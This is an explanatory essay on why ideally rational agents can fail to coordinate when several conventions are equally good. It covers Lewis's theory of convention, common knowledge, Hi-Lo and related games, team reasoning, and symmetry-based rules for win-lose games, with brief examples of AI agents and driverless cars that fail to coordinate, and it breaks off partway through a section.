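# Why perfect reasoners can fail to coordinate when several conventions are equally good

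## Coordination games with several equally good solutions

A coordination game is a situation in which two or more agents do well only if their choices fit together. Game theorists see such games in much of ordinary life, including which side of the road people drive on, what they accept as money, and which words they use. Often several arrangements would work equally well. Drivers are as safe on the left as on the right, provided they all keep to the same side. If two agents have no settled arrangement and no chance to talk, they can fail to coordinate even when they want the same thing, each knows that the other wants it, and both reason without a mistake. This is because neither can work out from the goal alone which of the equally good options the other will choose.

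The philosopher David Lewis, in *Convention* (1969), took one of his examples from his home town of Oberlin, Ohio, where the telephone service used to cut off every local call after three minutes. Suppose Ann has phoned Ben and the line goes dead. Both want to go on talking. If both ring back, each hears an engaged tone, and if both wait, neither phone rings. They get through only if one rings while the other waits, and it hardly matters to either of them who does which. Writing 1 for a restored call and 0 for none, with Ann's number first in each cell, gives this table:

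| | Ben rings back | Ben waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann rings back** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Ann waits** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

Ann and Ben are the players, and the table is a payoff matrix. Its numbers are payoffs, which roughly measure how much each player wants each outcome. Each player chooses without seeing what the other has chosen. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own choice. The telephone game has two Nash equilibria in which neither player chooses at random: Ann rings and Ben waits, or Ben rings and Ann waits. In either one, a player who alone switched would lower their own payoff from 1 to 0.

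In a pure coordination game, all players receive the same payoff in every outcome, and several combinations of choices are best. This game qualifies because the two numbers in each cell are equal and more than one cell is best. Lewis uses the term a little more widely, for any game in which the players' interests coincide perfectly, even if only one outcome is best. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of what can go wrong when AI systems interact, distinguishes identical preferences, which a pure coordination game requires, from merely symmetric ones. Two people who each want the same prize for themselves have symmetric preferences and are rivals, while two team-mates who win or lose it together have identical preferences. Human team-mates seldom have exactly the same preferences, since each may also want to score the winning point. Designers can much more easily give two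 AI systems precisely the same goal.

The players in the telephone game have to do different things, but Lewis thought their coordination could still be described as doing the same thing. If the options are "ring back if and only if you made the original call" and "ring back if and only if you did not", Ann and Ben succeed exactly when they pick the same option. This description works because both of them know who phoned whom. Two agents with identical programs and no such difference between their positions would fail at this game, because whatever one does, the other does too.

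Qi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination*, cite reports of driverless cars from a single company blocking one another in narrow junctions and car parks, and attribute the problem to this sameness. *Waymo standoff blocks Miami Beach intersection*, in Miami New Times, describes a video of two driverless taxis sitting motionless at a junction until one turns right. Nobody has established why they stopped, so the video illustrates the problem but is not evidence of its cause.

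Qi and colleagues also simulated such a meeting. Two vehicles came face to face in a corridor with a side path. One had to pull into the side path while the other drove through, and either vehicle could take either role. The researchers ran each pairing 100 times. Vehicles with a fixed commitment to the same solution always got past each other, and those with fixed commitments to opposite solutions never did. When both vehicles used a priority rule, giving way to whichever was closer to the contested stretch, they succeeded in 76% of runs. They failed when the two distances were nearly equal and noise led them to different conclusions about which vehicle was closer. The vehicles had separate destinations and lost time by waiting, so their interests, unlike Ann's and Ben's, did not coincide perfectly.

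### Convention and common knowledge

The people of Oberlin solved their problem soon after the cut-offs began. The original caller would ring back while the other party waited, and newcomers learned the practice from neighbours or experience. Lewis remarks that other rules would have worked almost as well, such as having the person who received the call ring back, or the older of the two, or the one whose name came first in the alphabet. The actual rule was slightly better because the original caller was more likely to remember the number, but this advantage was tiny compared with the value of having some rule that both parties followed.

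Lewis built his definition of convention on cases like this. In his first, rough version, a regularity in how the members of a population behave in a recurring situation is a convention when everyone conforms to it, everyone expects everyone else to conform, and everyone prefers to conform provided the others do, because the situation is a coordination problem and general conformity solves it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out his fuller version, which adds that everyone has roughly the same preferences over the possible combinations of actions, and that there is an incompatible regularity that everyone would have wanted everyone to follow if nearly everyone had been following it. All of these conditions must also be common knowledge.

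The clause about a rival captures the idea that conventions are arbitrary in that they could have been otherwise. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes Lewis's account as arguably still the received view among philosophers, though nearly every part of it has its critics. Tyler Burge, for instance, imagined an isolated people whose religion teaches that theirs is the only possible language. He argued that their language is still conventional, so the participants in a convention need not know of any alternative. The present problem requires only the part of the account that survives these disputes, namely that a convention is one of several workable ways of acting together, and that people follow it because each expects the others to.

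Researchers who train artificial agents often define conventions without reference to expectations. *ConventionPlay* (2026) groups policies (complete rules for acting) into conventions by how well they score when paired. Policies earn a high joint return when their conventions are compatible and a low one when they are not.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes an experiment that trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an older language model, on the American rule of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another copy on an Indian rule of pulling over to the left. When paired in simulated traffic, the two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 trials, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. The experiment created the conflict deliberately, so the figures show how much damage a clash can do, but not how often clashes would arise on their own.

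The last ingredient is common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of students who each know that their instructor will be late. If each supposes that she alone knows it, the fact is mutual knowledge but not common knowledge. It becomes common knowledge once a student announces it to the room.

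The layers of expectation matter in coordination because each player's best choice depends on what the other expects. Ann should ring back if she thinks Ben will wait. Ben will wait if he thinks she will ring, and whether he thinks so depends on what he believes about her beliefs. An established convention gives them matching expectations at every level they consider. Two strangers in a town with no convention may have common knowledge of the payoff matrix and of each other's rationality, yet have no expectation about who will ring.

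### What blind choice achieves

Suppose such strangers choose at random. It is simplest to use a game in which they succeed by picking the same option, such as two friends who want to dine together and care nothing about which restaurant it is. Let there be k options, with a payoff of 1 to both players for a match and 0 otherwise. If Ann picks option i with probability pᵢ and Ben independently picks it with probability qᵢ, the chance that they match is

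p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + pₖqₖ.

When both choose uniformly, every p and every q equals 1/k, so the sum has k terms of 1/k² and equals 1/k. With two restaurants, two of the four equally likely combinations match, so the friends meet half the time. With ten options, ten of the hundred combinations match, so the chance is one in ten.

Choosing uniformly is nevertheless a Nash equilibrium. If every q is 1/k, the sum above equals 1/k times the total of Ann's probabilities, which is always 1. She gets 1/k whatever she does, whether she chooses at random or always picks the first option, so she can't gain by changing. The same holds for Ben when Ann chooses uniformly.

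The uniform equilibrium is a poor one. With ten options, each player has an expected payoff of 0.1, whereas both would get 1 if they settled on any one option. Of all the mixtures two players could share, the uniform one gives the lowest chance of a match. If both put half their probability on the same option and spread the rest evenly over the other nine, they match about 28% of the time instead of 10%. The uniform equilibrium is also fragile. If Ann comes to think that Ben favours option 3 even slightly, say with a probability of 11%, her best reply is to choose option 3 every time.

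Listing the equilibria does not help, because two players could each have the complete list and still go to different restaurants. The list has 1,023 equilibria. In ten of them, both players choose the same single option. The rest correspond to the sets of two or more options, with both players choosing uniformly at random from the same set.

### Hi-Lo, the stag hunt and the battle of the sexes

Other coordination games also have more than one equilibrium, and people sometimes run them together with the pure tie. Lewis himself counted most of them as coordination problems, since he asked only that the players' common interest outweigh their differences. Failure in them can have other causes, though. The simplest is the Hi-Lo game, in which one way of matching is better for everyone:

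| | Ben: High | Ben: Low |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: High** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Ann: Low** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both players choosing Low is still an equilibrium, because neither gains by switching alone. But the payoffs distinguish High from Low in the same way for both players. Whether that is enough to prove, within standard theory, that both should choose High is a harder question than it looks. Many machine learning problems are similar, because some conventions may earn a much higher joint return than others, as *ConventionPlay* notes. In a pure tie, the payoffs give the players no basis for choosing one option over another.

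In the stag hunt, which goes back to Rousseau, the better solution is also the riskier one. Two hunters can bring down a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone:

| | Ben: Stag | Ben: Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: Stag** | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| **Ann: Hare** | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

A hare is worth 1 whatever the other hunter does. The stag is worth 2 if both hunters go after it and nothing otherwise, so Ann should hunt it only if she thinks Ben is more than 50% likely to join her. The threshold depends on the payoffs. Lewis works through a matrix in which a player needs to be more than 90% confident in the partner, so a player who is only 80% sure does better to hedge. Hunters who end up with hares may have reasoned well but not trusted each other enough. Trust is not the problem with the two restaurants, because neither is a safer place to wait for someone who may not come.

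The battle of the sexes brings in a conflict of interest. Both players would rather dine together than apart, but Ann prefers Luigi's and Ben prefers Fabio's:

| | Ben: Luigi's | Ben: Fabio's |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: Luigi's** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Ann: Fabio's** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Here the players have something to bargain over, and each may hold out for their favourite restaurant. There is also an equilibrium in which each goes to their favourite with probability 2/3. They then meet with probability only 4/9, and each has an expected payoff of 2/3, less than the 1 they would get by meeting at the other's favourite. The telephone game becomes very similar if the person who rings back has to pay for the call, because each would then rather wait.

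None of these explanations applies to a pure tie. The players' aims cannot be at fault, since every outcome is worth the same to both. Weak reasoning cannot be at fault either. Lewis proved that if a two-player game has finitely many options, perfectly coinciding interests and only one equilibrium, then at least one option is never the best reply to anything the partner might do. Removing that option leaves a smaller game of the same kind, so the players can repeat the step until each has a single option left. Players who can follow this argument, and who trust each other to follow it, will coordinate. In the restaurant game they cannot eliminate even one option, because every restaurant is the best reply to a partner who is going there.

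*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* points out that in a two-player game where one side wins what the other loses, a player can work out an equilibrium strategy alone, and that strategy guarantees a certain payoff whatever the opponent does. An equilibrium strategy carries no such guarantee in a coordination game with several equally good solutions. If both players choose option 3, they are in equilibrium, but a player who chooses option 3 earns nothing when the partner chooses option 7.

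Yet people match far more often than one time in k, even with strangers and on unfamiliar problems. In experiments by the economist Thomas Schelling, which Lewis reports, people who could not communicate often did much better than chance. What besides rationality and shared aims leads two agents to choose the same convention?

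## The argument that rationality does not choose between them

An example by the philosopher David Gauthier, which Sugden retells in *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, shows why reasoning alone might not settle a tie. In 1910 Ann is travelling from Leicester to London, and Ben has promised to meet her off the train that arrives at five past twelve. When it is too late to get in touch, both realise that two trains arrive at that minute, one at St Pancras and one at Marylebone. Ann does not mind which train she takes, and neither minds where they meet. Each gets a payoff of 1 if they go to the same station and 0 otherwise.

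"Rational" has a narrow sense here. A rational player chooses whatever has the highest expected payoff given her beliefs. The psychologist Colman (2003), in *Cooperation, psychological game theory, and limitations of rationality in social interaction*, sets out the two assumptions that game theorists usually add. The rules and payoffs of the game are common knowledge, together with everything that follows from them, and so is the rationality of every player. The argument then has four premises:

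1. A rational player chooses the best reply to what she expects the other player to do.
2. What she expects depends on how she thinks the other player will reason.
3. The other player's reasoning depends in turn on what he expects her to do.
4. Nothing in the payoffs, in the players' rationality or in their common knowledge of it stops this regress at one option rather than another.

If all four are true, Ann and Ben can reason perfectly and still have no reason to prefer one station to the other.

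### Three levels of expectation

Let p be the probability Ann assigns to Ben going to St Pancras. Her expected payoff is p if she goes there and 1 − p if she goes to Marylebone, so she should choose St Pancras if p is above one half. To find p, she has to work out what Ben will do. He will go to St Pancras if q, the probability he assigns to her going there, is above one half. Ann therefore needs to know q, but q depends on what Ben thinks p is, and p is the number she is trying to find.

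Here is what she could believe at three levels:

| | Beliefs that lead Ann to St Pancras | Beliefs that lead Ann to Marylebone |
|---|---|---|
| **What Ann expects Ben to do** | Go to St Pancras | Go to Marylebone |
| **What Ann thinks Ben expects her to do** | Go to St Pancras | Go to Marylebone |
| **What Ann thinks Ben thinks she expects him to do** | Go to St Pancras | Go to Marylebone |

Both columns are coherent, because each belief supports the one above it and neither column requires Ann to think that Ben has made a mistake. The pattern continues however many rows are added. Swapping the names of the stations turns one column into the other, so any argument from the payoffs for the left-hand column works just as well for the right-hand one.

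Suppose that Ann holds the beliefs in the left-hand column and Ben holds the equivalent of those in the right-hand column. She goes to St Pancras, he goes to Marylebone, and they miss each other. Each makes the best choice given what they expect the other to do. Each also believes that the other is rational, that the other believes them to be rational, and so on at every level. Their expectations are wrong, but nothing they know could have corrected them.

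This fits a result that Colman reports from the game theorists Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce. In a two-player game, the options that a player can justify by consistent beliefs about a rational partner are those that survive a repeated elimination much like Lewis's. Both stations survive it, as both restaurants did.

An older argument, by the founders of game theory John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, shows that if a game has a uniquely rational solution, that solution must be a Nash equilibrium. Each player could work out the other's part in the solution, and would follow their own part only if it was the best reply. But the argument does not show that every game has such a solution. The train game has three equilibria, one at each station and one in which both players toss a coin.

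Gauthier nevertheless thought that ideally rational players could anticipate each other. He argued that if the facts of the game are common knowledge, each player's reasoning from those facts must be open to the other. Sugden argues that this tacitly assumes a single rational way of reasoning that leads to one answer in every game. Game theorists sometimes picture this as an authoritative book that lists the one rational choice for every player in every game. Its recommendations would have to be equilibria, but many possible books meet that condition, including one in which everyone goes to St Pancras and one in which everyone goes to Marylebone. A book based only on the payoffs would have to treat the stations alike, so its only definite advice could be to toss a coin, and Ann and Ben would then meet half the time.

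### Gilbert's argument

The philosopher Margaret Gilbert (1990) argues more broadly, in *Rationality, coordination, and convention*, that philosophers who use game theory, including Gauthier and Lewis, have often overestimated what rationality alone can achieve. She claims that rational agents in a coordination problem will not necessarily reach an outcome even if they all like it best, or even if it is the only Nash equilibrium. The second claim may be too strong for games in which the players' interests coincide perfectly, since Lewis showed that players with finitely many options can find a unique equilibrium in such a game by elimination.

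Gilbert argues that a successful precedent does not help either. Suppose Ann and Ben met at St Pancras last week. Ann has reason to go back only if she expects Ben to go back, and he is in the same position. Most people would expect a repeat out of habit, but Gilbert does not assume that the players have habits.

Gilbert argues that common knowledge of generally accepted personal principles is not enough either. Suppose Ann and Ben have each personally adopted the principle "go to St Pancras", and both know this. Because Ann adopted her principle by herself, she can also drop it by herself, and it would be rational to do so if she came to expect Ben at Marylebone. Ben can therefore rely on her principle only if he knows what she expects of him, and the regress starts again.

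Gilbert suggests that rational expectations may require commitments like those that people make by agreement. She argues that a social convention, understood as a principle that belongs to a group, would be enough to support such expectations. An agreement to meet at St Pancras ends the regress because neither party can cancel it alone. But the pair must first have settled on St Pancras, and neither the payoffs nor their rationality could have given them a reason to choose it over the alternatives.

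### The same regress in Hi-Lo

Gilbert's claim is hardest to believe where one outcome is best for everyone, as in the Hi-Lo game. Sugden illustrates that game with two footballers who have no time to speak. One is about to pass the ball and the other is about to run for it. If both choose left, they have a 10% chance of scoring, and if both choose right, they have an 11% chance. If they choose different sides, they have no chance.

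In Sugden's story, their coach tells them the day before to choose right. The first player asks why, and the coach replies that they are most likely to score if both go right. The player answers that right is a good move for him only if his team-mate goes right too, and that the coach has given his team-mate no more reason to go right than he has given him. On the standard theory, the player has a point. If he expects his team-mate to go left, left is his best reply. He could expect this because he thinks his team-mate expects him to go left, and so on through higher levels of expectation.

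Selfishness is not the cause. The philosopher David Hodgson, who discovered the puzzle in 1967, imagined players who cared only about the overall good. Gold and Colman (2018), in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, show algebraically why concern for others makes no difference. Let x be a player's own payoff and y the partner's, and suppose the player gives weight λ to the first and 1 − λ to the second. The outcome is then worth

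λx + (1 − λ)y.

In Hi-Lo, x and y are equal in every cell, so this equals x for any value of λ, and a completely altruistic player faces the same payoffs as a completely selfish one.

Gold and Colman reject one of several shortcuts that seem to prove both players should choose High. It assumes that a partner about whom one knows nothing is equally likely to choose High or Low. With payoffs of 2 for matching on High and 1 for matching on Low, High is then worth ½ × 2 = 1 and Low is worth ½ × 1 = ½. But if this reasoning were valid, the partner could follow it too, would foresee a choice of High, and would choose High with certainty, which contradicts the assumption that the two choices were equally likely.

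Another shortcut is to choose High because its best payoff is higher than Low's and its worst payoff is no lower. Colman tests this by changing one number. In his version of Hi-Lo, both players get 6 for matching on High, 3 for matching on Low, and 0 if they fail to match. Suppose that Ben instead gets 7 when he plays Low and Ann plays High. Low is then better for Ben whatever Ann does, so she can be sure that he will choose it, and her best reply is Low. If she follows the shortcut, she still chooses High and gets nothing.

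Yet almost everyone who plays Hi-Lo in experiments chooses High, as Gold and Colman report, and it is hard to believe they are all reasoning badly. Philosophers and economists have proposed several ways to justify the choice, each adding to or replacing part of the standard theory. Any of them might also break the tie between the stations.

Assuming that the partner flips a coin at least gives a definite answer in Hi-Lo, and some psychological theories start from this assumption. In these theories, the simplest players choose at random, players at the next level make the best reply to them, and so on. In Hi-Lo, players at the second level choose High, and so does everyone above them. In the train game, each station is worth exactly ½ against a partner who chooses at random, so players at the second level have no reason to favour either. If they too choose at random, players at the next level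 are in the same position.

### Gauthier's principle of coordination

Gauthier proposed adding a principle to the standard theory. His principle of coordination applies where there is, in words that Colman quotes, "one and only one outcome which is both optimal and a best equilibrium". Each player should then take the action that can lead to this equilibrium, so the footballers should both go right. The principle cannot conflict with the requirement that rational choices form an equilibrium, because it only selects among equilibria.

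John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten built a similar principle into their general theory of equilibrium selection. But Gold and Colman report that the two men regarded it as a temporary workaround and that Harsanyi later gave it up.

Sugden doubts that the principle is one of individual rationality. Gauthier could say that each footballer does best by going right, given that the other will follow the principle. But the players need some reason to expect this of each other, and a recommendation that they both go right does not give them one. Sugden concludes that the principle is about what the players should do together, which the standard theory does not cover.

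Even if one accepts the principle, it does not apply to the train example. It requires a single best equilibrium, where one equilibrium counts as better than another if at least one player does better in it and nobody does worse. Meeting at St Pancras and meeting at Marylebone both give each player a payoff of 1, so neither is better than the other.

Gauthier saw this and suggested that the players redescribe their problem. Travellers in 1910 would probably have known that the line into St Pancras carried more passengers, which made St Pancras the more prominent station. Ann and Ben could choose whether to seek the prominent station or ignore prominence and pick a station at random, instead of choosing between the stations directly. They are certain to meet if both seek the prominent station, but meet only half the time if either picks at random. The new game has a single best equilibrium,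 so under the principle both players should seek the prominent station.

This works only if the players notice the same feature and expect each other to notice it. It is also disputed whether they then have any reason to act on it. Gilbert argues in *Rationality and Salience* that rationality alone gives them none. In any case, the redescription relies on a fact about the railways that is not in the payoffs. If Ann and Ben had known only that two equally good trains arrived at the same minute, they would have had no prominent option to look for.

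### Reasoning as a team

The coach in Sugden's story was trying to get the footballers to stop reasoning individually, where each player asks "what should I do, given what I expect you to do?" In team reasoning, which Sugden and the economist Michael Bacharach developed from Hodgson's work, each player asks "what should we do?" and then does their part in the answer. On this account, a rational player need not begin from an expectation about the partner and look for the best reply.

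In Gold and Colman's account of Hi-Lo, a player compares whole combinations of choices instead of her own two options. The pair does best if both choose High, so she chooses High as her part in that combination. If it is common knowledge that both players reason like this, both will choose High. They judge outcomes by the same standard as before, but they treat the pair, rather than each player separately, as making the choice.

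Weirich (2007), in *Initiating Coordination*, objects that team reasoning can lead someone to act against her own considered preferences. This objection is serious in games where a group's interests and a member's diverge, but it has little force in a pure coordination game, because whatever is best for the pair is also best for each player.

Gold and Colman doubt that reasoning about means to an end can justify thinking as a member of a team, because anyone judging whether to do so must already have adopted either the individual's goals or the team's. They still think that choosing High is rational for anyone who does think as a team member.

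In Sugden's version of team reasoning, a player reasons as part of a team only if she has reason to believe that her partner will too. She again needs an expectation about her partner, but it concerns how he reasons rather than which option he will pick. Bacharach allowed players to reason as a team without being certain that their partners would. Sugden has since loosened his theory so that a convention can qualify if it gives everyone more than they could guarantee for themselves, even if a better one is available. Low with Low can then count as a solution to Hi-Lo.

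Even if all these doubts are settled and Ann and Ben both reason as a team about the trains, they can correctly conclude that they should meet without Ann knowing where to go. A player who reasons as a team does her part in the combination of actions that is best for the group. Here two combinations that bring about a meeting are tied for best, one with Ann going to St Pancras and the other with her going to Marylebone. Gold and Colman build this limit into their account, in which players look for the outcome that is best for the group and act on it if it "exists and is unique".

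The same limit applies to theories in which players ask what they would have agreed to if they could have bargained. In Hi-Lo the answer is obvious. Ann and Ben would certainly have agreed on a station too, but they cannot work out from this which one. Sugden notes that Gauthier's later theory of rational bargaining has the same gap, since it specifies how much each player should get but may leave more than one way of getting it. Players who each imagine the bargain separately cannot settle on one of these ways by talking, as real bargainers can.

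### Intentions that the other player can foresee

The philosopher Paul Weirich keeps to individual reasoning and looks for a way to get it started. He agrees that some agents would be stuck in Hi-Lo. He calls them hyperrational, meaning that they choose acts only for the payoffs they expect from them. For such an agent, High is best only if the partner chooses High. She would not even take a pill that made her choose High, because the pill would make her more likely to do something she does not yet have sufficient reason to do.

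A fully rational agent, in Weirich's sense, can also assess the consequences of forming an intention. Suppose Ann forms an intention to choose High and Ben foresees it. His best reply is High, which gives Ann good reason to carry out her intention. Weirich compares the intention to an athlete's belief that she will win, which makes her play well enough to do so. The intention is justified because having it helps create the circumstances in which acting on it is best.

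In *Coordination and Hyperrationality*, Weirich (2018) uses this to reply directly to Gilbert. He accepts that hyperrational agents may fail to coordinate, but argues that fully rational agents may succeed by exercising the permissions that rationality gives them, without jointly accepting any principle. His argument leaves open that they may also fail.

The important step is that Ben foresees the intention. Weirich suggests that Ann might have announced it before the game, or that Ben might know her character well enough to predict it. Weirich says that he assumes this knowledge without explaining how the players get it. In Hi-Lo the assumption is fairly mild, because if Ben knows that Ann wants to start them off towards a good outcome, he can guess that she will aim for the better one.

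In the train example, Ann can form an intention to go to one of the stations. Weirich notes that an intention would save Buridan's ass, which starves in the old philosophical story because it cannot choose between two equally good piles of hay. But the ass can pick either pile, whereas Ann has to pick the same station as Ben. Ben may know that she is fully rational and will form some intention, and still not know which station she intends to pick. If he forms an intention of his own, it is as likely as not to be for the other station. An announcement from Ann would settle the matter, as would a known fondness for St Pancras, but neither follows from the payoffs or from her being rational.

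One could also reply to Gilbert that people always grow up among others who already follow conventions. They know that those around them grew up the same way, so they can have good grounds for expecting others to make the conventional choice. Unlike the other replies, this one can handle a tie if the players share the relevant upbringing. Their history then favours one convention over another, and someone equally rational who grew up elsewhere might have learned the opposite.

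### Equal reasoners and the names of the options

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed in the 1980s that ideal reasoners should take into account that they are alike. If Ann and Ben are equally rational and face the same problem, any reasoning that convinces one will convince the other, so they will make the same choice. Hofstadter called this superrationality. In Hi-Lo, the players then have only two outcomes to compare, both choosing High, which gives 2, and both choosing Low, which gives 1, so both choose High.

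Gold and Colman discuss a closely related idea from psychology, that people expect others to do as they do. They say most decision theorists would consider it irrational to act on this expectation. Ann's choice of High may be evidence that Ben will choose it too, but it does not cause him to, and on the usual view a rational agent considers only what her choice will cause. On another account, players choose as though their partner could anticipate their move and would make the best reply to it. This account also recommends High, without claiming that the players' choices depend on each other.

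Suppose, for the sake of argument, that all this is right and Ann and Ben are certain to choose alike. The payoff is 1 whether they both choose St Pancras or both choose Marylebone. Their likeness rules out the two outcomes in which they miss each other, but it gives Ann no reason to prefer one station to the other.

Two players who reason in the same way can still fail to meet, because the same reasoning does not guarantee the same choice. If it leaves them both indifferent between the stations and each tosses a coin, they will go to different stations half the time.

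Suppose that instead of tossing coins, they both use the same definite rule, such as "take the option at the top of your list". If Ann's timetable has St Pancras at the top and Ben's has Marylebone, they will go to different stations. They chose alike in that each took the top option, but they did not choose the same station. To meet, they must choose alike under a description that picks out the same station for both. Only exact copies in exactly the same situation could simply assume that they will.

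The names "St Pancras" and "Marylebone" provide such a description, and the example has relied on them from the start. Take them away and suppose that there are k options, which each player knows only by private numbers. Let every way of matching Ann's numbers to Ben's be equally likely. Whatever number Ann picks, the option she has picked is equally likely to carry any of Ben's k numbers. The chance that it carries the number he has picked is therefore

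1/k,

and this is true whatever rules they use, even if both use the same one. With ten options they succeed one time in ten, as they would by guessing. Colman makes the same point about simpler games such as calling heads or tails. People often match in them because they share a language in which heads comes before tails, and removing that language reduces their prospects to chance.

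## What can be settled from the structure of a game alone

Without the names of the stations, Ann and Ben can only guess. In some games, though, the pattern of wins and losses makes one option recognisable under any name. Goranko, Kuusisto and Rönnholm (2017), in *Rational coordination with no communication or conventions*, examined how well players can coordinate using this pattern alone. Their players know the game and know that they share a goal, but have never communicated and share no conventions.

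The games in question are win-lose coordination games. Each player has a finite number of options, and some combinations of options win while the rest lose. Everyone gets 1 if the players choose a winning combination, and everyone gets 0 if they do not. With two players, one can draw such a game as two columns of options and join two options by a line if they win together. The train game looks like this:

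```
Ann          Ben

A1 --------- B1

A2 --------- B2
```

The numbers are for the reader, and the players cannot use them. The drawing for the restaurant game with k options is the same, but with k separate lines.

### Renaming and structural rules

Renaming a game means giving the options new names, exchanging the players (which swaps the two columns), or both, while keeping winning combinations winning and losing ones losing. A symmetry is a renaming that leaves the game as it was, and two options are structurally equivalent if some symmetry carries one to the other. In the train game, exchanging the two lines carries A1 to A2, and exchanging the players carries A1 to B1, so all four options are structurally equivalent.

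A structural rule ignores names. For every game G and every player i, it specifies a set R(G, i) of permitted options, and the player may choose any option in the set. The set must contain at least one option. If a renaming turns G into G′, player i into player j and option c into option c′, the rule has to satisfy this condition:

c is in R(G, i) if and only if c′ is in R(G′, j).

A rule solves a game only if every combination of the options it permits wins. If some permitted combination loses, players who still coordinate have succeeded by luck rather than by solving the game.

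Structural rules need not be sensible. Goranko and colleagues give the example of choosing, whenever possible, an option that belongs to a prime number of winning combinations. They call a principle purely rational only if every ideally rational agent would follow it in every win-lose game. They don't define an ideally rational agent, so they can argue that their principles are purely rational but cannot prove it.

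### Avoiding losses, taking sure wins and eliminating dominated options

The least controversial principle is to avoid any option that loses whatever the others do, if there is an alternative. If two friends can choose between two restaurants and both know that one is closed, this is enough:

```
Ann          Ben

A1 --------- B1

A2           B2
```

A2 and B2 stand for going to the closed restaurant and have no lines. Ann chooses A1 and Ben chooses B1, and neither needs to know how the other reasons. If each also believes that the other avoids losing options, they know in advance that they will meet.

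Another simple principle is to choose an option that wins whatever the others do, if there is one:

```
Ann          Ben

A1 --------- B1
          /
       /
    /
A2 --------- B2
```

Here A2 wins against both of Ben's options, and B1 wins against both of Ann's, so either player can guarantee a win alone. But if each player also had an option that never wins, A2 would no longer guarantee a win, because Ben might choose his losing option. Ann could then rely on A2 only if she believed that Ben's reasoning would lead him to avoid that option.

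Players can solve more games by eliminating weakly dominated options. One option weakly dominates another if it wins in every case where the other wins and in at least one more. Goranko and colleagues illustrate this with three robbers from a children's book by Thorbjørn Egner, who want to steal a cake from the top of a high cupboard. Casper has a crowbar to open the front door, Jonathan has a lantern for the dark basement, and Jesper has the ladder, which they need whichever way they enter. A constable scatters them before they have agreed on an entrance, and each has to choose one alone. Casper can help only at the front door and Jonathan only in the basement, so each has a dominant option. Jesper has no dominant option, but he will find the partner he needs at either entrance.

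Sometimes one round of elimination is not enough. In the game that Goranko and colleagues call Z3, the lines form a single path through all six options:

```
Ann          Ben

A1 --------- B1
          /
       /
    /
A2 --------- B2
          /
       /
    /
A3 --------- B3
```

A2 weakly dominates A1 because A2 wins with both B1 and B2, while A1 wins only with B1. Likewise, B2 weakly dominates B3 because B2 wins with both A2 and A3, while B3 wins only with A3. If both players know this, they can cross out A1 and B3. A3 then wins only with B2, while A2 still wins with both B1 and B2. Similarly, B1 now wins only with A2, while B2 still wins with both A2 and A3. The players can therefore cross out A3 and B1 as well, so they meet on the middle line, A2 with B2.

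This goes further than Lewis's elimination method, which would keep A1 because it wins against B1 and is therefore a best reply to it. But Ann loses nothing by dropping A1, and she gains if there is any chance that Ben will choose B2.

In a longer path with n options on each side, the players need n − 1 rounds, and each round requires another layer of belief about the other's reasoning. They also have to remove all dominated options in each round at the same time. If Ann removes only A1 at first, B2 dominates both B1 and B3. She may conclude that Ben will choose B2 and that A2 and A3 are equally good replies. If Ben removes only B3 at first, he may conclude that B1 and B2 are equally good. If she chooses A3 and he chooses B1, they lose a game they could have solved.

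### Avoiding bad symmetries

Elimination cannot even begin in the next game, which has one isolated winning pair beside two identical components:

```
Ann          Ben

A1 --------- B1

A2 --------- B2
    \------- B3

A3 --------- B4
    \------- B5
```

No option weakly dominates another, but A2 and A3 are structurally equivalent, and so are B2, B3, B4 and B5. Any structural reason for Ann to choose A2 is therefore just as good a reason to choose A3, and the same holds for Ben's four equivalent options. Some of these combinations lose, such as A2 with B4. If both players chose at random from the two identical components, they would match only half the time. If they choose A1 and B1, which have no equivalents, they are certain to win.

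A combination of options has a bad symmetry if the players could form a losing combination by each picking one of their own options that is structurally equivalent to some option in the original combination, whether that option was theirs or their partner's. The principle is that players should never choose an option that occurs only in combinations with bad symmetries, unless all of their options are like this.

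The definition includes equivalents of the partner's option because a structural rule cannot distinguish the players either. This matters in the following game:

```
Ann          Ben

A1 --------- B1
    \------- B2

A2 --------- B3
A3 -------/
```

Ann can recognise A1 as her only option with two lines, and Ben can recognise B3 in the same way. Yet they lose if both choose their option with two lines, or if both choose one with a single line. They win only if exactly one player chooses the option with two lines, and nothing in the game determines which player that should be. If each chooses the option with two lines with probability p, their chance of winning is 2p(1 − p). This is at most one half, which is also their chance if they toss coins in the train game. Adding a separate winning pair to the drawing would let them solve the game, because both could choose that pair.

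Goranko and colleagues compare this kind of reasoning to Hofstadter's superrationality. A player looks for a rule that would let her coordinate with herself if she used it in both roles.

The same reasoning leads to the middle of Z3. The path looks the same from either end, so each end line has a counterpart at the other end, while the middle line is its own mirror image. Elimination and symmetry each solve some games that the other does not, though. The paper includes a proof that players can always follow both principles, provided they check for symmetries in the original game. In a game that consists of Z3 and two isolated pairs, for example, players can easily recognise the path and agree on its middle line. If they eliminate dominated options first, they reduce the path to a single line and are left with three identical pairs and no way to choose among them.

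### Why a rule cannot choose between interchangeable solutions

Bad symmetries are a problem for any structural rule. In the train game, suppose a rule permits Ann to choose A1. A2 is structurally equivalent to A1, so by definition the rule must permit A2 as well. The same argument applies to Ben. Each player may then choose either option, and they lose in two of the four resulting combinations.

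Adding more steps to the rule does not help, because its final answer still has to satisfy the same condition.

Interchangeable solutions cause no problem if every way of mixing them also wins. When Ann and Ben each have two options and all four combinations win, a structural rule cannot single out one combination, but it can permit all four because the players win whichever options they choose.

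### Simplicity against probability

The principles so far leave open some games that a structural rule could solve. One of them has an isolated pair beside a block of four options in which every combination wins:

```
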